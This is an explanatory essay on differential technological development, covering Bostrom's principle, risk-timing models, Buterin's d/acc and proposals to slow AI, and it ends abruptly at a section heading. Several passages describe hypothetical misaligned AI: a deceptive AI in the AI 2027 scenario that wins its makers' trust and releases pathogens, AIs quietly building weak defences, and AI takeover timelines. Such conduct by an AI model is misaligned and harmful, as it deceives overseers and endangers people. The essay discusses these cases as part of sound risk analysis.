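# Differential technological development: speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones

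## What does the principle say, and why should the order of technologies matter?

Differential technological development is the science and technology policy principle that society should delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, proposed it in 2002 in a paper on threats to human survival. People can accept the principle without being for or against technological progress as a whole, because it concerns the relative pace of technologies, such as whether a vaccine exists before the engineered virus it protects against. Later writers have changed its scope and emphasis. The best-known of their versions is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2023. Bostrom's first examples came mostly from nanotechnology and biology,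 but much of the present dispute concerns artificial intelligence.

### The argument of 2002

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People manage most hazards by trial and error, but that method fails for existential risks because the first error may leave nobody to learn from it.

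The case for the principle starts from Bostrom's claim that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and inspectors have little to look for when a technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories, so some people will get around a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violators do limited damage, but with destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be terminal.

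People can still influence how fast technologies develop and, potentially, the order in which they arrive. Bostrom's short definition is therefore to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", with priority for any that lessen the hazards of others. Slowing a dangerous technology can be useful even if it cannot be banned permanently, because the delay gives people time to build a defence. For example, if a ban gives way after fifteen years but the defence takes twelve to build, the defence will be ready in time.

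Bostrom's main example was molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build machines atom by atom. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to make than a worldwide defence against one, so without deliberate steering the replicator would probably come first. Ideally, defences would be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities, because a secret that many share is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, the same reasoning favours speeding up vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological warfare agents and the means of spreading them. Defence doesn't automatically keep up in biotechnology either. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of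 the vaccinated ones, and the details soon appeared in the open literature.

Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless "responsible" countries made it first and so widened their lead. Some technologies, including information technology, human intelligence enhancement, and surveillance, seemed to him worth promoting because they reduce many threats. He acknowledged in a footnote that dictators can use surveillance too, but still thought these technologies well worth promoting on balance. Calling a technology "dangerous" or "beneficial" therefore already involves a judgement about its net effects.

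### Superintelligence, early or late?

Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, among the technologies worth getting early. The same 2002 paper warns of a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. But Bostrom thought people would have to face this danger at some point whatever they did, while an early superintelligence would reduce other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom allowed one possible exception, for those who think it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds into computers,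 which nanotechnology would make much easier.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom restated the principle and took a more guarded view of this example. The new wording replaces "implementation" with "development" and singles out technologies that raise existential risk for delay. Bostrom was willing to grant that, if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Even then, it would remain open when each capability arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

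Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30% risk, and that a superintelligence that turns out well would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. So there is a case for developing superintelligence first, even though it is three times as risky.

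The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. By 2014 Bostrom saw several strong reasons to think the risk would fall over a few decades, mainly because researchers would have more time to work out how to control such a system. If the wait cuts the risk from 30% to 20%, the total risk of developing nanotechnology first is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, and that order becomes the safer one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) identifies other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, as the strongest reason for developing superintelligence sooner, but points out that slowing those technologies and speeding up protective ones also changes the order, without bringing superintelligence closer.

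Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, revisits the question of timing but considers only the interests of people who already exist, and who will die of something else if no powerful new medicine arrives. On that basis, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and for many settings of the model the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This result does not refute the 2014 argument. In a version posted on a discussion forum, Bostrom explains that the paper leaves out the impersonal standpoint, which gives future generations equal weight and so puts reducing existential risk first.

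### State risks and step risks

Whether faster progress makes people safer depends on the kind of risk, and the 2014 chapter distinguishes two. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Examples include the risk to a soldier whose head is above the parapet, to a species exposed to large asteroid impacts, and to a world in which rival powers hold nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends with it. Its size depends mostly on preparation, and going faster does not necessarily reduce it, just as running through a minefield at twice the speed does not halve the danger.

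Here is an invented example of a state risk. A dangerous technology arrives in year 10, and the protection against it arrives in year 14. Each unprotected year carries a 5% chance of disaster, and the protection eliminates the risk once it exists. Over n unprotected years, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Case | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of disaster |
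|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 18.5% |
| All technology twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 9.8% |
| All technology half as fast | Year 20 | Year 28 | 8 | 33.7% |
| Protection first | Year 14 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, speeding up all technology reduces the risk and slowing it all down increases it, so slowing down is not always the cautious choice. But speeding up only the protective technology is more efficient. Bringing it forward by two years, from year 14 to year 12, reduces the risk as much as doubling the speed of all technology, and bringing it forward another two years removes the risk.

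The benefit of acceleration also depends on assuming that the 5% risk applies to each calendar year, so that technology speeds up but the hazard does not. Bostrom's chapter describes a "universal accelerator" that would speed up everything and so change no outcome, because it would only relabel the time axis. If attackers in the example also worked twice as fast, they would make as many attempts in two years as they previously made in four, and the risk would stay at 18.5%.

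Now suppose the danger is a step that people cross once, in year 10. An unprepared crossing carries a 50% chance of disaster, and each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so ten years bring it down to 17.4%. If technology moves twice as fast and preparation does not, the crossing comes in year 5 with a risk of 29.5%. If technology moves at half speed, the crossing comes in year 20 with a risk of 6.1%. Slower progress is now safer, the reverse of the previous case. But doubling the pace of preparation alone also lowers the risk to 6.1%, without any delay. Relative pace matters more than overall pace mainly because a policy on overall speed can be right for one danger and wrong for another, while advancing protection relative to danger helps with both.

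The kind of preparation needed also varies. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give any war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Preparing for it would mean learning to live in peace, which may take generations of experience however clever people are, so calendar time is what matters. Controlling a superintelligence depends more on foresight and theoretical insight, so a shorter period with more capable researchers might work as well as a longer one with less capable researchers, or better.

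Bostrom judged in 2014 that state risk, the danger of staying at the current level of technology, was low. He thought a catastrophe would be very unlikely if technology were frozen for a decade, while ten more years of preparation might make the steps ahead much safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on his book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have found no civilisation around any of them, so something must stop nearly all potential civilisations from spreading visibly through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, since an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation that did so. Other dangers, perhaps ones that come before AI, would then deserve more weight, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom supposed. But the obstacle may just as well be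 the origin of life, which is long past, and the case for placing it in the future depends on a disputed way of reasoning from one's own existence as an observer.

Forecasts of engineered pandemics roughly follow the pattern in the table, with the danger rising and then falling. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) draws on a tournament in which 170 people, half of them subject experts and half forecasters with a strong record, debated long-run risks. Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used their answers to calculate the yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The experts' answers imply 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.41% from then to 2050, and 0.13% for the rest of the century. If faster science brings forward both the rise and the fall, people spend less time in danger. The forecasters expected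 a much lower risk and hardly any decline, from 0.06% to 0.05%, and nobody knows how much of the decline either group would credit to science.

### When technologies come in pairs

Work on one technology often brings on another, a relation Bostrom calls a technology coupling, so the order of technologies is harder to change than the last row of the table suggests. One technology may be a necessary precursor of the other, or such an obvious application of it that somebody is bound to pursue it.

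Anyone who wants to speed up a protective technology has to consider what else the same work will speed up. Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain in software. Suppose an emulation would be easier to control than an AI built from scratch, and funders therefore pushed for emulation to come first. Their push would produce a great deal of knowledge about how brains work. Engineers might use that knowledge to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some features of the brain without reproducing any person's mind or values. If neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous of the three, the push for emulation could lead to the worst outcome. Even a successful emulation might only delay the problem, because the transition to a more powerful artificial system would still lie ahead.

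### Does overall speed change the order?

So far overall speed and order have appeared as separate levers. Two arguments deny that they are separate, and they point in opposite directions.

Clancy argues that new capabilities are expensive at first and become cheaper, so governments and large companies have them before small groups do. People who want to cause mass death are few and must recruit in secret, while a vaccine developer can hire openly and raise money. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in every thousand of the country's workers, and no non-state group has ever built a nuclear weapon.

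In the model, the stock of scientific knowledge that people can turn into technology grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of the resulting capabilities is protective and a share o offensive. Defenders, being large organisations, can use the whole current stock, A. Attackers lag T years behind, so they have only A/(1 + g)^T. Dividing the defenders' protective capabilities by the attackers' offensive ones gives

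(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

The ratio rises with the growth rate g because more progress happens during the lag when growth is faster. This holds even if science yields far more dangerous technologies than protective ones. With a ten-year lag and equal shares, the ratio is 1.22 at 2% annual growth and 1.48 at 4%.

AI could erode that lead. Clancy supposes that it hands small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. Writing a for the attackers' old stock, they now have a + x(A − a). Substituting A/(1 + g)^T for a and cancelling A, the ratio becomes

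s / ( o × [ x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)^T ] )

Clancy's appendix has a 1 in place of the first x in the brackets. This must be a mistake, because setting x to zero should give the earlier formula, and with the printed version it doesn't. After the correction, Clancy's conclusion that faster science favours defence still holds as long as x is below 1. But the ratio now cannot exceed s/(ox), however fast science grows. If AI passes on half of the frontier, faster growth can therefore at most double the ratio that defenders would have with no growth. In the numerical example, going from 2% to 4% growth now raises the ratio only from 1.10 to 1.19.

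Two limits apply even without AI. The ratio depends on growth over the past T years, so a single burst of progress helps only until attackers catch up. A favourable ratio also does not guarantee safety, since one very effective weapon can outweigh many partial defences. Clancy did not rely on the effect either. By Clancy's rough estimate, a year's worth of better science would cut the annual danger by 0.26%, but it would need to cut annual extinction risk by about 2% to offset bringing the dangerous period a year closer.

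Faster growth can also improve safety by making people richer. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a larger share on protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a growth model on this idea in 2020. In the model, faster growth can shorten the dangerous period because societies can pay for safety sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) treats state risk and transition risk separately. The step example above shows why this is needed, since spending fewer years in danger doesn't help if the danger lies in the transition.

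The opposing argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses an older term, "friendly AI" (FAI). Yudkowsky expected alignment to need a long series of insights, each depending on the one before, so adding people would not speed it up much. He thought unfriendly AI looked easier to build from many separate pieces and would gain more from computing power. Since economic growth supplies both people and computers, it should speed up dangerous AI more than alignment, and Yudkowsky wished the deadline for solving alignment were 2055 instead of 2035.

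Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that growth also pays for alignment research and produces more gifted people to do it. It does, but it also pays for AI research in general, most of which works against alignment. He did not recommend trying to slow the world economy, which he thought would have very small effects and many risks. One commenter objected that growth is too blunt a measure, because a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth while speeding up research with military uses.

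Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other premises but disputed the direction of the effect. Grace (2013) argued in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that economic growth without much population growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several people would have done side by side, which helps the projects that are hard to divide.

Whether growth makes AI alignment arrive too late can depend on whether it adds researchers or makes each one faster. In a hypothetical case, dangerous AI is 20 years away and alignment needs 15 years of work that can't be divided among researchers, so alignment is ready five years early. If growth doubles the number of researchers, dangerous AI arrives in year 10, but alignment still takes 15 years and comes five years too late. If growth instead doubles each researcher's speed, dangerous AI still arrives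 in year 10, but alignment is ready after seven and a half years.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject Yudkowsky's premise about alignment in an interview cited in a reply in the forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* If research is automated, extra computing power allows more simulated researchers to work in parallel, which is the kind of growth that worried Yudkowsky. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that each AI system can also become more intelligent and develop better research judgement, which would speed up sequential work too.

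Clancy and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they have different dangers in mind. Clancy's attackers are small groups that lag behind the frontier, and the whole benefit of speed comes from that lag. Yudkowsky's danger comes from the best-equipped developers, who are at the frontier and have no lag. When the lag T is zero, the growth rate drops out of Clancy's formula, leaving s/o. The deciding assumptions for a terrorist group's bioweapon are therefore how long the lag is and how much of it AI removes. If the danger is a superintelligence that its own makers cannot control, the deciding assumption is whether alignment research can absorb extra people and computers as readily as the work that makes AI more capable.

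## How did later versions, including Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, change the principle?

### From technologies to knowledge and institutions

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extended Bostrom's principle from technologies to knowledge. In *Intelligence Explosion* they defined differential intellectual progress as prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this meant that research on making AI safe should outpace research on making it more capable, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone could build an unsafe one.

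The essayist Brian Tomasik argued in 2013 that philosophy, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation should also advance ahead of technology, because they help people use new tools well. Differential progress, the broadest version of the principle, covers all of these. Including them makes sense because a treaty or a trained inspectorate can reduce a danger as much as a device can, but it also makes it harder to sort protective advances from dangerous ones. Researchers can measure a vaccine's effect on infections, but they can't run a trial of wiser government, and better cooperation can speed up dangerous projects as well as safe ones.

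Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford returned the focus to technologies in *Differential technology development* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They divided protective technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself to make it less harmful. A defensive technology protects people from the risky technology's effects, and a substitute does the risky technology's job at lower risk. For a coal-fired power station, carbon capture equipment would be a safety technology, a sea wall would be defensive, and solar panels would be a substitute.

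The three kinds need cooperation from different people. The station's owner has to install the carbon capture equipment, but a coastal town can build a sea wall without asking the owner. Solar panels help only if buyers of electricity want them, and a terrorist will not switch to a substitute because he wants to cause harm. Under this classification, AI alignment research produces safety technology, so it depends on AI developers choosing to use it.

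Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon had largely left open who would choose which technologies to speed up or slow down. Sandbrink and colleagues addressed governments, research funders, philanthropists and companies, which already decide what to fund or permit.

### What d/acc adds

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and trusting markets to deliver it. A month later, Buterin (2023) replied in *My techno-optimism* and agreed with much of it. He thought the past century's gains in life expectancy outweighed even its wars and famines, and that delaying technology by a decade would be extremely harmful. But he denied that the pursuit of profit is enough to produce the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels improved so much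 because concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them for decades.

Buterin named his alternative, d/acc, after e/acc ("effective accelerationism"), a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. The d can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He traced the core idea to writing on differential technology development, including Sandbrink's paper, and described d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) praised Buterin's essay for bringing together ideas that people often think are in tension, instead of only calling for everyone to stop or go faster.

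Under d/acc, a protective technology should make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority. Surveillance, which Bostrom listed in 2002 among the technologies worth promoting, may favour defence but usually centralises power.

Buterin sorted defence into four areas. Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but he thought resilient infrastructure was more underrated, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example was Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Biological defence includes far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light inactivates airborne germs. For cyber defence he proposed zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing their identity.

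Information defence covers cases where reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is, as often happens with misinformation. Buterin's example was Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum rate the correction as helpful.

Buterin accepted that sorting technologies by whether they favour attack or defence is imperfect. For instance, he counted nuclear weapons as favouring attack but nuclear power as neutral. He thought such borderline cases didn't justify dropping the principle, just as disputes about the meaning of freedom don't justify dropping freedom.

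### Defence and freedom

Bostrom valued protective technologies because they reduce risk. Buterin added a second reason, which was that he thought free societies do better where defence is easy. One of his examples was Switzerland, which gives great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He attributed its survival partly to its mountains, and contrasted it with the easily invaded Eurasian steppe, which he called the opposite of a "governance utopia". These are selected cases, and he gave Swiss political strategy some of the credit, so they illustrate the claim but are weak evidence for it.

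Buterin's account of the mechanism is more persuasive. When people have no defence against a harm, somebody has to decide who is causing it and stop them, and he thought groups find this hard to do democratically. He had seen an example in Gitcoin Grants, which funded projects around Ethereum. It used quadratic funding, which matches donations in a way that favours projects with many small donors. Some of the largest grants went to controversial social media personalities, so Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated the result.

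Defensive technology reduces the need for such decisions. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody needs to pursue the people who spread a disease.

### Who chooses, and how much to delay

The two tests also explain why Buterin didn't want a central body to pick the technologies. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argued that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He pointed out that major governments had funded the research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. His extreme example of central control was a scenario Bostrom had imagined in 2019, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads sound and video for machines to monitor.

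Open-source vaccines and security tools often make little money, so somebody still has to decide what to fund. Buterin proposed spreading that decision among many people. He admitted that quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest, so he suggested another system called deep funding. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a third. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates the answers to the rest, and the system gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors. This decentralizes judgements about what has been valuable, but it doesn't obviously help with judging which future technologies will favour defence, as Buterin's principle requires.

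Buterin also put more weight on acceleration than Bostrom did. Bostrom doubted that bans could last, but he valued the delay they provide. Buterin thought holding technology back works only in some places and for limited periods, because whoever cheats most gains an advantage. He counted nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but did not expect such strategies to work forever.

### Buterin's view of AI, 2023 to 2026

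Buterin made a partial exception for AI from the start. In 2023 he called it a new type of mind that might overtake humans, and he thought that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a nuclear war, might leave no survivors. But he rejected having one international consortium build it, because the consortium could become a world government. In each of nine small online polls he ran, a majority preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. Respondents to such polls are not a representative sample, but he concluded that no institution is trusted enough to build it alone.

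Buterin was also sceptical of having many AIs keep one another in check. The strongest might improve itself and pull ahead, and even a stable balance among AIs could leave humans as something like pets. He preferred to develop AI as a tool that people steer closely, then connect it to human brains and perhaps eventually upload human minds into computers, making humans part of the superintelligence.

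This plan included no specific way to slow dangerous AI while people built the defences. AI safety researchers objected that the defences might take decades, but superintelligence might be only six years away. Buterin called this objection the most compelling argument against his first essay, and in January 2025 he named two measures he would support if the danger was high and time was short.

The first was legal liability for harm. He preferred to start with users, because they decide what an AI does, but many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he thought the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service should be liable too. He also suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, such as the operators of a hacked laboratory. This would speed up defence by giving them a reason to secure their equipment in advance.

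The second, if liability proved too weak, was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. This let Buterin propose a central control despite his distrust of central power. But because all three signatures would be required, any one signatory could still threaten to withhold its own and stop every chip in order to get something it wanted.

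Buterin called both measures temporary stopgaps. He expected laptops to match the supercomputers of the time in about five years, so the pause would help only if people used it to build defences.

In July 2025 Buterin again wrote that slowing superintelligent AI would be good, and favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also warned against exempting the military, which he considered the main source of risk. By late 2026 he was arguing mostly about who should lead. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised a strategy called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", under which people who think their AI company is reckless should resign and tell the public why. Alexander wanted to keep open another option, "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as possible, use the lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught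 up. Plan C was not his first choice, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, used one of Alexander's own ideas to argue against Plan C. Alexander had once distinguished weapons that work better for people who are in the right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin put a head start in AI in the second category, because any group convinced of its own goodness can adopt Plan C. He saw little practical difference between this careful version of a race and an openly nationalist one.

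According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin added that if several labs adopted the plan, they would start treating one another as threats. He proposed spreading defensive AI tools widely and dividing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, among several countries so that no single organization holds them all. This addresses the worry about concentrated power better than it addresses Alexander's worry that careless companies will lead if only the careful ones stop.

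It's less clear whether Buterin still thinks that slowing AI can work. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026), an article published in a German web magazine in early November 2026, reported that he considers it hopeless to try to slow AI. If that is accurate, he has become more pessimistic since 2025. But this is a journalist's paraphrase, and Buterin may still want a slowdown even if he doesn't expect one. His case against Plan C doesn't settle the question, because he could oppose a race without believing that anyone can stop it.

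### Can defence keep up?

Several of Buterin's encouraging examples, such as the clean-up of city smog, are problems that people fixed after years of damage. People may not get a second try with superintelligence, as Bostrom argued about existential risks in general. Buterin answers that the defences should exist beforehand. He developed this answer in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a deceptive AI wins the trust of its makers and the American government, then releases a dozen engineered pathogens in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, reposted Buterin's reply with critical comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

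Buterin's main complaint was that only the attacker's abilities improve in the scenario. If cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029, as they have in the scenario, people should also have much better protection against disease. He estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid tests that prompt infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 reduces that to about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink because each case would cause fewer than one more.

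Those factors are Buterin's rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone has the protection. If each measure instead reached only half of the situations in which the disease could spread, independently of the others, the three factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2. Their product is about 2.9, so each measles case would still infect about five people. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly people install the protections, as well as on how well they work.

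A more general objection is that attack may be inherently easier in some fields. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this is true of biology and of critical infrastructure, where operators may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. Buterin expects computer security to favour defence eventually, because developers will be able to use the same powerful AI as attackers to find flaws before they release a program. He conceded that an attacker who gets such an AI first would find many flaws in the short term. His argument is also weaker for older software, such as a power station's control system, that is hard to switch off and update.

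Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI raised a further problem in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), arguing that defence would have to succeed in every domain because an attacker needs only one opening. If defences in four domains each had a 90% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all four would hold only 66% of the time. Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that one domain favouring attack is not in itself a failure, since strength elsewhere can compensate. That is plausible for a conquest, which requires an attacker to succeed at several things, but less so for a pathogen that could kill most people on its own.

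Buterin partly concedes the point in his response to *AI 2027*, where he makes biological defence depend on three other conditions. The leading AI must not control the local authorities that provide physical security, be able to hack their systems, or persuade people that they need no protection. He adds that defence doesn't have to be perfect, since a good chance that its attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This deterrence works only on attackers with something to lose, so it would do little against a group that wants to die along with everyone else.

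Kokotajlo doubted that anyone trustworthy would be in a position to prepare defences, though he did not dispute that careful preparation could counter any particular attack. Buterin wanted individuals to have AIs loyal to them that would protect them from manipulation, but in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that the same AIs planning the attack would develop the defensive technologies, and could leave some out or build poor versions. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask human experts for their own list of promising defences and treat any good one its AI had missed as a warning sign.

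Much therefore depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of trustworthy ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained why growth at an accelerating rate worried him. Suppose two AIs follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. But if capability doubles in the first six months, grows fourfold in the next six and eightfold in the six after that, the leader is first twice, then four times, then eight times as capable. A similar effect helps the defenders in Clancy's model because they are ahead, but the effect helps the attacker when a misaligned AI is ahead.

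Kokotajlo thought a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose. He also expected that aligning its AIs would put a company more than three months behind. Davidson replied that a six-month gap seemed manageable, because even a superintelligence would need years to build the factories and other physical infrastructure for a takeover, and defenders could use those years too.

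## Can anyone steer the order in which technologies arrive?

Defenders can be ready in time only if somebody sees a danger coming and can speed up the defence or hold back the danger. In their 2022 preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues treated these as two separate tests, asking whether people can anticipate what a technology will do and whether they can change when it arrives. They concluded that both are "sometimes viable", and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps that conclusion. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) makes nearly the same division for AI, between risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, and capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

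### Foreseeing what a technology will do

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can change a technology most easily while it is new, when they cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

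Some effects are easier to foresee. *Differential Technology Development* points out that aircraft could plainly carry bombs, and that in 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote about using genetic engineering to improve human health, decades before anyone could do it. The dilemma is also a bigger problem for delaying dangerous technologies than for speeding up protective ones, because protection requires less foresight. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of any airborne disease, including one that nobody has predicted, but a regulator who wants to delay a dangerous technology has to know which one it is.

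### Changing when it arrives

The order in which technologies arrive is often accidental. Sandberg sees no strong reason why inoculation had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas. If an order was accidental, people might have changed it, but that doesn't show that anyone can do so on purpose.

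Sandbrink and colleagues' main evidence that the order can be steered is low-emission energy. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and a century later governments were worried enough to pay for alternatives. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Demand grew, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply, and prices fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Without such support, solar power would probably have become cheap much later.

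Part of this success carries over to AI. Cheap panels spread around the world, so a few governments could change the timing without everyone's agreement, and the same could happen with a new vaccine or a free tool for securing software. But a company that wants a powerful AI cannot buy alignment research instead, the way a power company can buy solar panels instead of a coal-fired power station. Climate damage also builds up over decades, so a late start was still useful. And the success was mostly in speeding up the protective technology. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024, because growing demand for energy absorbed much of the new supply.

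Attempts to hold technologies back have a mixed record. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but people could easily copy the code and send it over the internet. After the government restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, private funders and states paid for it. Other attempts have been more successful. In 1995 countries agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used on the battlefield. Governments could not keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the materials and equipment, and only nine states have the weapons.

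Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. AI only partly meets these conditions. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which few companies can afford. But demand is very high, the companies answer to different governments, and anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can easily copy them. Bans affect research and commercial development more than they affect the technology itself, since researchers and businesses mostly work in the open and want to stay within the law. This is a reason to slow AI companies rather than try to suppress AI.

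### Would competitors build it anyway?

Many people object that if careful developers delay a technology, less careful ones will build it first. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* answers this objection by listing valuable technologies that people have slowed, often without a treaty, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, and genetic changes to human embryos. American regulators blocked trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser, but a country that wins a race to build an AI nobody can control may be destroyed along with everyone else. It therefore has a selfish reason not to hurry.

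Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable, but they give weaker support to the idea that people can slow the right things. When regulators delayed a strep A vaccine, they slowed a protective technology, the kind that differential development is meant to speed up. Sandberg attributes the success of bans on human cloning to very low demand, whereas demand for AI is high. Grace's point about selfish reasons applies only to developers who believe the danger is real, since a company that thinks its own AI will be safe still has reason to race.

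Bostrom described a further limit in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Sandberg gives the standard example of a nuclear chain reaction that anyone could set off with household ingredients. Physics might have allowed this, but nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials that are expensive to refine. Slowing such a technology would help only for a while, because somebody would eventually make it. However long the delay, mass surveillance may be the only defence against household nuclear bombs that could be sped up. Bostrom still endorsed differential technological development, but he thought that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

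### Hastening protection alone: a model of nuclear proliferation

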